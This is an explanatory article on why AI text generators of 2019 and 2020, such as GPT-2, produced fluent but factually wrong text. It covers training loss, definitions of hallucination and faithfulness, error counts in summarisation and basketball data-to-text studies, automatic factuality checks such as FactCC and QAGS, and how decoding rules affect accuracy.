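# Factual errors in AI text generators of 2019 and 2020, and why fluent machine-written text still contains them

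## How the text generators of 2019 worked and what counts as an error

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. To write, it picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In 2019 and 2020, a few of these programs became good enough that people could mistake their news articles and social-media posts for human work. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, built two of them, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built another, Grover, to study machine-written fake news. The programs' texts were mostly grammatical and their style suited the subject, but they often had wrong names, dates and places, and could contradict themselves within two sentences.

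GPT-2 came first, and the later models kept its basic method. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, reporting that it had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size is how many it has. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training text of its predecessor, GPT. It was mainly an increase in scale. Researchers use "scale" to mean parameters, training text and the computation spent on training, taken together. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released only a much smaller version at first and the full model in November 2019.

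*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2 by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains how the company chose those 8 million pages. The team wanted pages that a person had already picked out, so it took links posted by users of Reddit, a discussion site, and kept those with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for votes from other users. The team treated the score as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or funny. Nobody checked the pages for truth. The collection has no links from after December 2017. It also leaves out Wikipedia, the largest collection of reference articles on the web, whose editors do check facts. Many of the tests that the team planned to run draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

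### Training on the next token

GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually one token each, while rare words are split into several. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

Write a text x as a series of tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The chain rule of probability turns the probability of the whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

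p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The model computes each factor on the right, so it can assign a probability to any text even though it only predicts the next token.

Training needs a number for how bad the guesses are. That number is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

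L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives the real next token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.001 adds 6.9. Training goes through the text and repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers L.

Researchers often report the exponential of L, called perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Radford and colleagues tested four model sizes on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model must predict. Perplexity fell from 35.1 for the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, to 8.6 for GPT-2. When GPT-2 guessed the last word wrongly, its guess was usually a word that could continue the sentence but not end it.

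### One sentence, token by token

Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and treat each word and the full stop as one token. The probabilities below are invented, but the procedure is real.

| Token | Text before it | Probability | Addition to the loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | nothing | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| capital | The | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| of | The capital | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Australia | The capital of | 0.01 | 4.61 |
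| is | The capital of Australia | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| . | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The total loss is about 17.8, an average of about 2.5 over the seven tokens. Most of it comes from words that nobody could have predicted, such as "capital" after "The". Grammar helps predict "of" and "is", and knowledge of Australia helps predict one of the seven tokens.

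If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 at the same place, the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." has a total of about 18.3, half a point worse than the true one. Replacing "is" with "are" in the true sentence instead, at a probability of 0.001, raises the total by 5.7. With these numbers, the grammatical error raises the total about eleven times as much as the wrong capital does. Real figures would vary a good deal, but the false sentence will always share six of its seven tokens with the true one, and a model can get very good at predicting those six while it is still unreliable on the seventh.

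The same probabilities govern writing. If the program stops after "is" and draws the next token at random according to its probabilities, it writes "Canberra" five times in ten and "Sydney" three times in ten, with equal smoothness. (The rule for choosing, called decoding, has effects of its own on accuracy.)

### Where truth enters the loss

Suppose a share f of the training texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" and the rest with "Canberra". If the model gives "Sydney" the probability q and "Canberra" the probability 1 − q, its average loss at that point is −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest when q = f, so the model minimizes it by giving each continuation a probability equal to its share of the training texts, whether or not the resulting statement is true.

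Choosing likely words helps accuracy when the training text repeats something correct many times. The Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in GPT-2's training text, and Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce the whole speech from its first sentence and a half when it always chose the most likely token. This method works less well when a wrong answer is more natural to write. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 answered California, with a probability of 59.2 percent. The correct answer is Alaska, but California has the most people, and most sentences about the "largest state" may refer to population.

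Besides mistakes, the training text contains fiction, and no label separates a page about The Lord of the Rings from a page about Brexit. It also contains statements that were true when written but no longer are. Janet Yellen chaired the US Federal Reserve until February 2018, two months after the latest links in GPT-2's training data, so a model that fits this text perfectly will still name her as chair.

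In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training small GPT-2-type models favours true answers when true and false ones are equally common. The training text consisted of mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability, counted against all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. With random errors, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) gave it 59 percent. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, it gave 48.8 percent, and the small shortfall came from the length of the answers. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed much the same contrast. Training therefore favoured the correct answer modestly when the errors were unpredictable,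 but not when they followed a consistent rule. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs.

Krestnikov concludes that in these settings the training objective has no inherent "truth compass", although one false rule of a narrower kind did lose out to the correct answers, for reasons that are still unknown. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version after finding that the usual way of measuring the preference had exaggerated it three- to fourfold. The withdrawals make the remaining result easier to trust, but it comes from a single-author preprint that studies toy problems in synthetic mathematics and makes no claim about commercial models.

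Truth can also help prediction more directly, because false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked at news articles in which annotators had marked each event as having certainly happened or certainly not. About 2 percent of the mentions were certainly false, and two false ones appeared in the same article twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood in a text can therefore predict the rest of it slightly better.

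They measured the improvement with a small artificial dataset in which each training example states two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. When the number of possible answers is very large, identifying whether the first fact is correct reduces a model's loss on the second by H₂(ρ) bits, where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). The reduction is one bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Their small models developed an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones.

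Truth matters in training only where it makes the next token easier to predict, so this should not be read as a drive towards accuracy. In that artificial world, "true" just means the answer that the training text usually gives. After a false first statement, the model becomes less confident of the correct answer to the second, because falsehoods follow falsehoods in its training text. The signal helps the model continue a conspiracy theory consistently as much as it helps with an encyclopedia article.

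### What went wrong in GPT-2's samples

At release, OpenAI listed three failures: repetitive text, sudden and unnatural changes of topic, and what it called failures of world modelling, such as sometimes writing about fires burning under water. A sentence about an underwater fire can read fluently because its words normally appear together, and only a reader who knows that water puts out fire will notice that it is false.

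OpenAI also estimated that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. Samples were "reasonable" about half the time on topics that the training text covers heavily, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or the Lord of the Rings, but they could be poor on technical or obscure subjects. This estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, as the post gives no count of samples. A sample can also be reasonable to read while its facts are wrong. OpenAI said in a footnote that it chose the samples in the announcement by hand.

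The best-known GPT-2 sample is a news story about unicorns in the Andes, which Radford and colleagues picked from ten attempts. The first sentence names the animals after "their distinctive horn", and the second calls them "four-horned". GPT-2 can process about a thousand tokens at once, so the first phrase was still in its input when it generated the second, and missing context cannot explain the contradiction.

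The samples that the team did not select are more telling. In one that continues an article on Muslim Spain, GPT-2 wrote that the Muslims left the peninsula after "the victory of Ferdinand IX. in the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189". Spain never had a Ferdinand IX, and the famous battle of Poitiers against a Muslim army took place in France in 732. In the same sentence, GPT-2 correctly dated Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem to 1187, but that event has nothing to do with Spain. It first put the Christian reconquest in 1092 and 1095, then a little later dated it from 1229 to 1492. Given the same opening, the smallest model put the Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC and wrote that the Danube ran from Gibraltar into southern Spain. The larger model's mistakes are harder to spot because they at least come from the right part of history.

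Another unselected sample continues an article about American soldiers of the Civil War. It introduces a Captain Dall, born "during the Revolution" in 1829, about half a century after the Revolution took place. He joins the army in 1836, aged seven. After some thirty years of service he is promoted to second lieutenant, two ranks below captain. Each clause reads like part of a regimental history, but the clauses can't all be true of one person.

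OpenAI acknowledged in the fact sheet it published with GPT-2 (quoted by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download) that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction", and it did not support uses that need the text to be true. When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote that misuse would become more likely if the output grew more reliable and coherent. By that reasoning, the errors gave some protection against misuse at the time.

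### Fluency, accuracy, faithfulness

People who complain that a model "makes things up" can mean several things, which researchers name separately. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text reads, whether or not it is true. Factual accuracy is how true its statements are. Faithfulness is how closely a text keeps to what its source supports, when the model is given one, such as an article to summarise or a table to describe. Inconsistency is a model contradicting itself, within one text or between answers to the same question.

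Hallucination is the loosest of the terms. It covers model output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by its source. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, similarly defines them as output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to its context.

Suppose a model has to summarise an invented leaflet that reads, in full, "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Building began in 1931." The date is a misprint for 1913. The model might write any of these five sentences.

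| Sentence | Fluent? | True of the world? | Supported by the leaflet? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building of Canberra began in 1931. | yes | no | yes | factual error, though faithful |
| Canberra lies inland. | yes | yes | no | unfaithful, though accurate |
| Canberra is a port on the Indian Ocean. | yes | no | no | hallucination on either test |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia, whose capital is Sydney. | yes | in part | in part | inconsistency |
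| Canberra capital are of the Australia. | no | yes | yes | failure of fluency only |

The misprint is hard to classify because the model did what a summariser should do and still told the reader something false. The inconsistent sentence is the only one of the first four that a reader can recognise as wrong without an atlas or the leaflet, because its two halves cannot both be true. But a model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

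Researchers disagree about whether a statement such as "Canberra lies inland" counts as an error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation it first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation it came to mean anything the document does not support, even if it is true. As models began to answer questions without a document, it shifted towards meaning false statements about the world. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may well call that a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering may call it correct.

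They propose that whoever runs a test should state what counts as the reference (a document, a database, the world), how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. A claim that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts is "unknown" and does not count. With the leaflet as the only reference, "Canberra lies inland" would be unknown, although the older usage in summarisation counts it as a hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) found several overlapping schemes in use and no common framework. Two teams can therefore count correctly and still report different hallucination rates for the same five sentences.

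## Invented facts in summaries and data reports, 2017 to 2020

There is much less disagreement over what counts as a hallucination when a program has to rewrite a source that the reader can also see. Readers can check a summary of a news article against the article itself, without the history book they would need to check GPT-2's account of Muslim Spain. Researchers therefore began counting invented facts in summarisers and in data-to-text systems, which turn a table of figures into prose, in 2017, more than a year before GPT-2.

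A typical system of the time had two neural networks, one that encoded the source as numbers and one that wrote the new text a word at a time. Its training loss was much like GPT-2's, except that each prediction also depended on the source, and the words to predict came from the reference, a text that a person had written about that source. Larger language models have since replaced these systems, so their error rates are out of date, but later work on hallucination reused many of the definitions and checks.

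### Basketball reports from score tables

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 professional reports on NBA games, each paired with a table of the game's statistics. Each record in a table has an entity, a type and a value, for example Russell Westbrook, points, 50. The average table has 628 records and the average report has 337 words, so a program must choose which records to mention as well as report them accurately.

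To count errors, they trained a second program to turn the reports back into records. It pairs each name with each number in the same sentence and predicts what the number measures. From a sentence in which the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95, it should extract the record "Miami Heat, points, 95", which a computer can check against the table. The program was over 90 percent accurate on reports outside its training data, but it found only about 60 percent of the facts the tables support.

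For comparison, the team wrote a simple template program that fills numbers into fixed sentences, such as one for each of the six highest scorers. The table below gives results on the development games. BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 100, is based on the word sequences a text shares with the reference.

| Text | Extracted facts that match the table | Matching facts per report | BLEU |
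|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 91.8% | 12.8 | 100 (compared with themselves) |
| Template program | 99.4% | 49.7 | 6.9 |
| Neural system, joint copying | 47.0% | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Neural system, conditional copying | 71.1% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

Both neural systems could copy values straight from the table. The joint-copying system chose each word from the table's values and ordinary vocabulary together. The conditional-copying system was much more accurate because it first determined whether to copy and, if so, chose only from the table's values. The template program got almost everything right but had the lowest BLEU score, because its stiff sentences shared few phrases with a sportswriter's.

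One report by the better neural system covers a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City. It opens with a 117–91 win for the Jazz and gives both teams the same season record. It later contradicts itself by describing a Rockets win in front of their home crowd, and attributes the win to a slight advantage they gained when they "out-rebound the Rockets" by 49 to 49. Despite these errors, the system had learned basketball phrases like "19 percent from deep" very well.

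Paid raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, checked sentences from 20 games against the tables. They found 1.48 contradicted facts per sentence with conditional copying. With joint copying, they found 2.31 contradicted facts per sentence and only 1.65 supported ones. The professional reports had 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence, which seems high for sportswriters with the statistics in front of them, so some of the contradictions may be the raters' mistakes. I trust the gap between humans and machines more than the exact counts.

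Some of these errors start in the training data. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) found that the human-written reports in RotoWire include details that the tables don't support, including details about schedules and the setting of the game. A system trained on these reports learns to include such details, but can't get them from the tables. The home crowd in the Jazz report is probably an error of this kind.

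### Headlines and one-sentence summaries

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) made an early count of news summaries containing invented facts. They used Gigaword, a news collection in which the first sentence of each article is the source text and the headline is its summary. They checked a standard neural summariser's output for 100 randomly chosen sentences and judged 68 summaries faithful, 27 fake and 5 too incomplete to tell.

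In one source sentence, officials postponed the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees. The system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". Every content word comes from the source, but the grammar connects the wrong ones. Cao and colleagues noticed that the system tended to treat any noun near a verb as its subject or object.

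The team extracted short statements of who did what from the source and fed them to the summariser as a second input. The number of fake summaries fell from 27 in 100 to 6. The team judged the summaries itself and the sample was small (27 in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 36 percent), but an improvement of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues ran a much larger count at Google for *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's introductory sentence serves as the reference summary, and the rest is the source text. For each of 500 articles, three trained annotators read five one-sentence summaries, four from neural systems and one from the BBC journalist. The annotators marked every stretch of words that the article did not support and sorted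 it into one of two classes.

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. One article reported that the Conservatives had just chosen Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote that the candidate was "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, as when another system called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

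Intrinsic hallucinations include more than contradictions of the source, which is how people often explain them. Maynez and colleagues also include the description of Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", because nothing in the article confirms it.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy source words) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
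| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S (Transformer, the network type behind GPT-2) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S (Transformer pretrained on general text) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

A summary counts as hallucinated here if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. The journalists in the last row added unsupported material about as often as the machines did, which is the most surprising result in the table. A BBC introduction, used as the reference summary, often contains a first name or a date that is missing from the rest of the article. A model that closely fits such references will add unsupported material to three summaries in four, just as GPT-2 reproduces the proportions of true and false statements in its training text.

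Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' additions, which were presumably true, but they found that most of the machines' additions were false. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google Search confirmed only about one in ten of BertS2S's hallucinated summaries as true, and about one in thirty of PtGen's. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The real share may be a little lower, since a summary counted as true only when all three annotators agreed.

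BertS2S started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. Its share of faithful summaries was only 2.2 points above PtGen's, while its share of summaries that were unfaithful but true was 5.2 points higher. Pretraining improved the system's guesses more than its faithfulness to the article. Whether that counts as progress depends on one's view of adding true facts that the article doesn't contain, as with "Canberra lies inland" in the leaflet example. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions where they improve the summary, and note that the field had reached no consensus.

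They also fine-tuned a small GPT model, which wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate". They left it out of the human count because its automatic scores were poor. That decision is slightly awkward, since they later found these scores to be a weak guide to faithfulness.

The rate of invention also depends heavily on the dataset, so a hallucination rate means little unless the dataset is named. *FEQA* (2020) reports another human annotation, in which two systems trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, where the references are editors' bullet points and the output stays close to the article's wording, were significantly more faithful. Conflicts with the source were more common on CNN/DailyMail, while invented material was more common on XSum.

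### Why counts of shared words miss a wrong date

All these systems scored well on ROUGE, the standard automatic measure for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference summary. That count divided by the length of the summary is the precision P, and divided by the length of the reference it is the recall R. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

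Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, give a pair of sentences that shows the problem:

- Reference: Brad Pitt was born in 1963
- Generated: Brad Pitt was born in 1961

Five of the six words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83. The true sentence "His year of birth is 1963" shares only one word in six with the reference and scores 0.17. ROUGE gives "1963" the same weight as any other word, although the year is the only part a reader would look the sentence up for.

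The Bosnian headline is a similar case. The reference was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". The false summary has nine words and shares four of them with the five-word reference, which gives a precision of 4/9, a recall of 4/5 and a score of 0.57. This is well above the system's average of 0.34 on the whole test set.

Goodrich and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by swapping dates, places and people within the introductions of Wikipedia articles, for example by giving Barack Obama's wedding date as his date of birth. The corrupted texts still scored 97 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. ROUGE can show whether a summary covers the right topic, but it can't distinguish a true summary from a false one on the same topic. Three kinds of automatic check for making that distinction appeared in 2019 and 2020.

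### Comparing extracted facts

Goodrich and colleagues, who worked at Google, published their own check in May 2019. It reduces each text to triples of subject, relation and object, and works in three steps:

1. A trained model extracts the triples from the reference and from the generated summary.
2. The program keeps only those triples whose subject and relation occur in both texts.
3. It divides the number of generated triples that match the reference exactly by the number of generated triples it kept.

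For the sentences about Brad Pitt, the triples are (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963) and (Brad Pitt, born in, 1961). They have the same subject and relation but different objects, so the factual accuracy is 0 out of 1. The check can catch subtle mistakes. One summary of a Wikipedia article gave the actor Peter Duryea, born in 1939, his father's birth year of 1907, an error that is easy to miss because 1907 appears in the reference.

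The second step discards some invented facts before the count, such as an Oscar credited to Duryea when the reference doesn't mention prizes. The check also compares the summary with a human-written reference rather than the source, so it can't show whether the source supports a claim. The extractor handled only the kinds of facts that Wikidata (the fact database linked to Wikipedia) records, such as birth dates and professions. The team reported that a "not" or an unusual phrase could make it fail.

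Four raters scored the accuracy of 30 summaries about actors and 30 on random subjects to test whether the check matched human judgment. The best version of the check had a correlation of 0.67 with the raters on actors, compared with 0.64 for ROUGE-2. On random subjects the correlations were 0.45 and 0.44. With only 30 summaries in each set, these leads are far too small to show that the check is better. The test may also have favored ROUGE, since the raters, like ROUGE, compared each summary with the reference. The stronger evidence for the check comes from the corrupted Wikipedia texts, where the extraction model's score dropped to 65 while ROUGE-1 barely changed. FActScore later used the same idea of breaking a text into small facts to check text written without a source.

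### Testing whether the source entails each sentence

A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence. Large collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction already existed, so researchers could train a classifier on them and apply it to summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tried this in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) and got a balanced accuracy of about 52 percent, where guessing gives 50.

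They blamed the training data. The existing collections mostly match one short sentence with another, while a summary sentence may draw on several parts of an article. Labelling enough summaries by hand would have cost too much, so they manufactured the examples:

1. Take a random sentence from a news article. The article supports it, so it counts as consistent.
2. Translate it into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back. The result is a paraphrase and also counts as consistent.
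3. Swap a name, number or pronoun for a different one, or add or remove a "not". The result counts as inconsistent.
4. Duplicate or delete a few words at random, so that the classifier gets used to clumsy machine writing.

FactCC, a BERT classifier, was trained on just over a million examples, including some with altered facts, such as a \$12.6 million debt changed to \$3.45 million. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74 percent on 503 summary sentences that its developers had labelled by hand.

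The FactCC classifier learned the errors that its makers had thought of. Most of the mistakes they found when they inspected its results involved breaches of common sense, which are easy for people to see but hard to produce with a rule. It also reads one summary sentence at a time, so it misses errors that lie between sentences, such as events in the wrong order. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, states that nobody can simulate every type of error. Another survey, *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), adds that FactCC fails on summaries that rephrase their source heavily. Those summaries also contain the most invented material.

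Maynez and colleagues got better results with an ordinary entailment classifier. On their XSum summaries, its scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1. One possible reason the same approach nearly failed at Salesforce is that Kryściński and colleagues trained without "neutral" pairs, in which one sentence neither follows from the other nor contradicts it. Extrinsic hallucinations often fall into this category. The two teams also used different summaries and different measures of success, so the results don't directly conflict.

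Maynez and colleagues used entailment to pick the best of four systems' summaries for each article, which raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5 percent, from 26.9 percent for BertS2S alone. They warn that the measure is easy to game, because a system that copies the first sentence of every article will get a perfect score.

### Comparing answers to questions

The third approach came from two groups within weeks of each other in the spring of 2020. Besides its annotation, *FEQA* proposed a check based on questions, and so did Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, whose version has the name QAGS. The idea is that a question about the summary should have the same answer in the source. QAGS works like this:

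1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions to which they could be the answers. The program keeps the 20 most probable questions.
2. A question-answering model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
3. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares, again as an F1 score, and averages over all questions.

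One article in their examples describes the knife attack by Usman Khan at Fishmongers' Hall in London. The summary called him Faisal Khan and placed the attack in a Cambridge University building. The two answers to "Where did the attack take place?" had no words in common, so they scored 0. The answers for the attacker's name, "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan", still scored 0.5 because the surname matches. This last step compares words, as ROUGE does, so it can give partial credit to a wrong fact. It can also penalize correct answers. Asked where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers are right, but they scored 0 because they share no words.

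The usefulness of this approach also varied with the dataset. On 235 summaries from CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best shared-word measure. On 239 summaries from XSum, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13. Squaring the QAGS correlations shows that it accounted for 30 percent of the variation in human judgments on CNN/DailyMail but only 3 percent on XSum.

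Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions from XSum by hand to find out why. Most were sensible, and the question-answering model almost always answered them correctly from the summary. When it had to find the answer in the full article, it got 32.5 percent of them wrong although they seemed answerable. The weakness was in reading comprehension, which could be expected to improve with better models, but using a stronger model did not raise the correlation at the time. Errors in verbs are a separate problem because questions about names or noun phrases may miss them.

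Maynez and colleagues built their own question-based check, but it had a correlation of just 0.04 with faithfulness. In one of their summaries, a coal mine collapses "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The check generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, got the answer "coal" from both the summary and the source article, and counted the match in the summary's favour.

The one direct comparison of QAGS and FactCC used 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one faithful sentence and one unfaithful one. QAGS scored the faithful sentence higher in 72.1 percent of pairs and FactCC in 70.0 percent, a difference of about eight pairs.

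### Human marking and the 2022 comparison

All of these results use human judgment as the standard, but those judgments were inconsistent. When three crowd workers judged the same sentences for Kryściński and colleagues, their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.25 when a version of FactCC highlighted suspicious words, and the workers took a fifth less time. Wang and colleagues found higher agreement, though it was lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

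A yes or no for a whole sentence also doesn't show how many errors it has or where they are. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, worked on a procedure for people to check texts like the basketball reports. The related *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) invited other teams to submit programs or human protocols for finding the errors. Each submission lists the errors with their position, wording and category, and the organisers compare this list with a standard one. Mechanical Turk workers marked the errors in the training and test data, according to *Generation Challenges* (2021), which reports the results. This marking is slow, but it shows developers specific errors to fix, unlike an average score of 0.57.

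By 2022 there were many automatic checks, but their inventors had tested them on different texts with different statistics. Honovich and colleagues (2022) gave them a common test in *TRUE*. According to *TrueTeacher* (2023), the summarisation part of this test consists of five sets of human judgments, including those collected by Maynez and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Honovich and colleagues recommend using ROC AUC instead of correlations. ROC AUC is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect check gets 1. This is closer to what a user needs to know, which is whether a particular summary is safe to rely on.

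Entailment and question-based checks did best, and combining them did better still, which suggests that they catch partly different errors. The entailment model in the comparison had 11 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the BERT model behind the earlier FactCC, and the question-based check Q² used a model of the same size to write and answer its questions.

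## How the method of choosing words changes accuracy

The accuracy of generated text depends partly on decoding, the rule that turns a model's probabilities into words. Researchers can change this rule without changing the model, which lets them separate errors caused by how words are chosen from gaps in what the model has learned.

### Decoding rules applied to one birth year

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Clara Hobbs was born in". Clara Hobbs and the probabilities in this example are invented. Her birth year is 1898, and the model writes a year as two tokens, here "18" and "98". The model gives "19" a slightly higher probability than "18" as the first token, but its prediction of the second token is much more certain after "18" than after "19".

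| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (0.45) | 98 (0.80) | 0.360 |
| 18 (0.45) | 99 (0.10) | 0.045 |
| 18 (0.45) | ten others (0.01 each) | 0.045 in total |
| 19 (0.55) | 02 (0.40) | 0.220 |
| 19 (0.55) | 03 (0.30) | 0.165 |
| 19 (0.55) | 01 (0.20) | 0.110 |
| 19 (0.55) | ten others (0.01 each) | 0.055 in total |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Here it picks "19" and then "02", so it always gives the wrong year, 1902, even though 1898 is the most probable year in the table.

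Beam search keeps several partial texts and searches for the most probable complete text. With a beam of two, it keeps both "18" and "19", extends each, and selects 1898 (probability 0.36) over 1902 (0.22), so it always gives the correct answer in this example.

In pure sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, so it writes the correct year, 1898, in 36 percent of attempts and a wrong year in the other 64 percent.

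Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, after scaling up their probabilities so that they add to 1. With k = 2, the probability of "98" after "18" rises from 0.80 to 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89. The right year has a probability of 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.40, so top-k sampling is wrong 60 percent of the time.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, both possible first tokens stay in the set, but after "18" the set contains only "98". The error rate at this setting is 55 percent.

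Samplers often apply a temperature t as well, raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Pure sampling from the table is wrong 61 percent of the time at t = 0.5 and 73 percent at t = 0.2. Lowering the temperature reduces errors slightly at first, because it makes "98" more likely after "18", but then increases them, because it also makes the wrong first token more likely.

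If Clara Hobbs's birth year were 1902 instead, greedy decoding would always be right and beam search always wrong, while pure sampling would be wrong 78 percent of the time. Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable text and give the same answer every time, so their accuracy depends on whether the model gives high probability to the right answer. Sampling adds errors on facts that the model has mostly learned. If a model gives the right birth year a probability of 0.9, pure sampling still gets it wrong one time in ten.

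### Why the most probable text repeats itself

Searching for the most probable text can make longer passages repetitive, even though it looks like the safer choice for accuracy. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of OpenAI's story about unicorns in the Andes and generated the continuation using beam search with a beam width of 32. GPT-2 attributed the discovery to researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over.

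The researchers generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and counted those that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase occurring at least three times in a row. They also used perplexity to measure how predictable each kind of text was to GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.66% |
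| Beam search, beam of 16 | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% |

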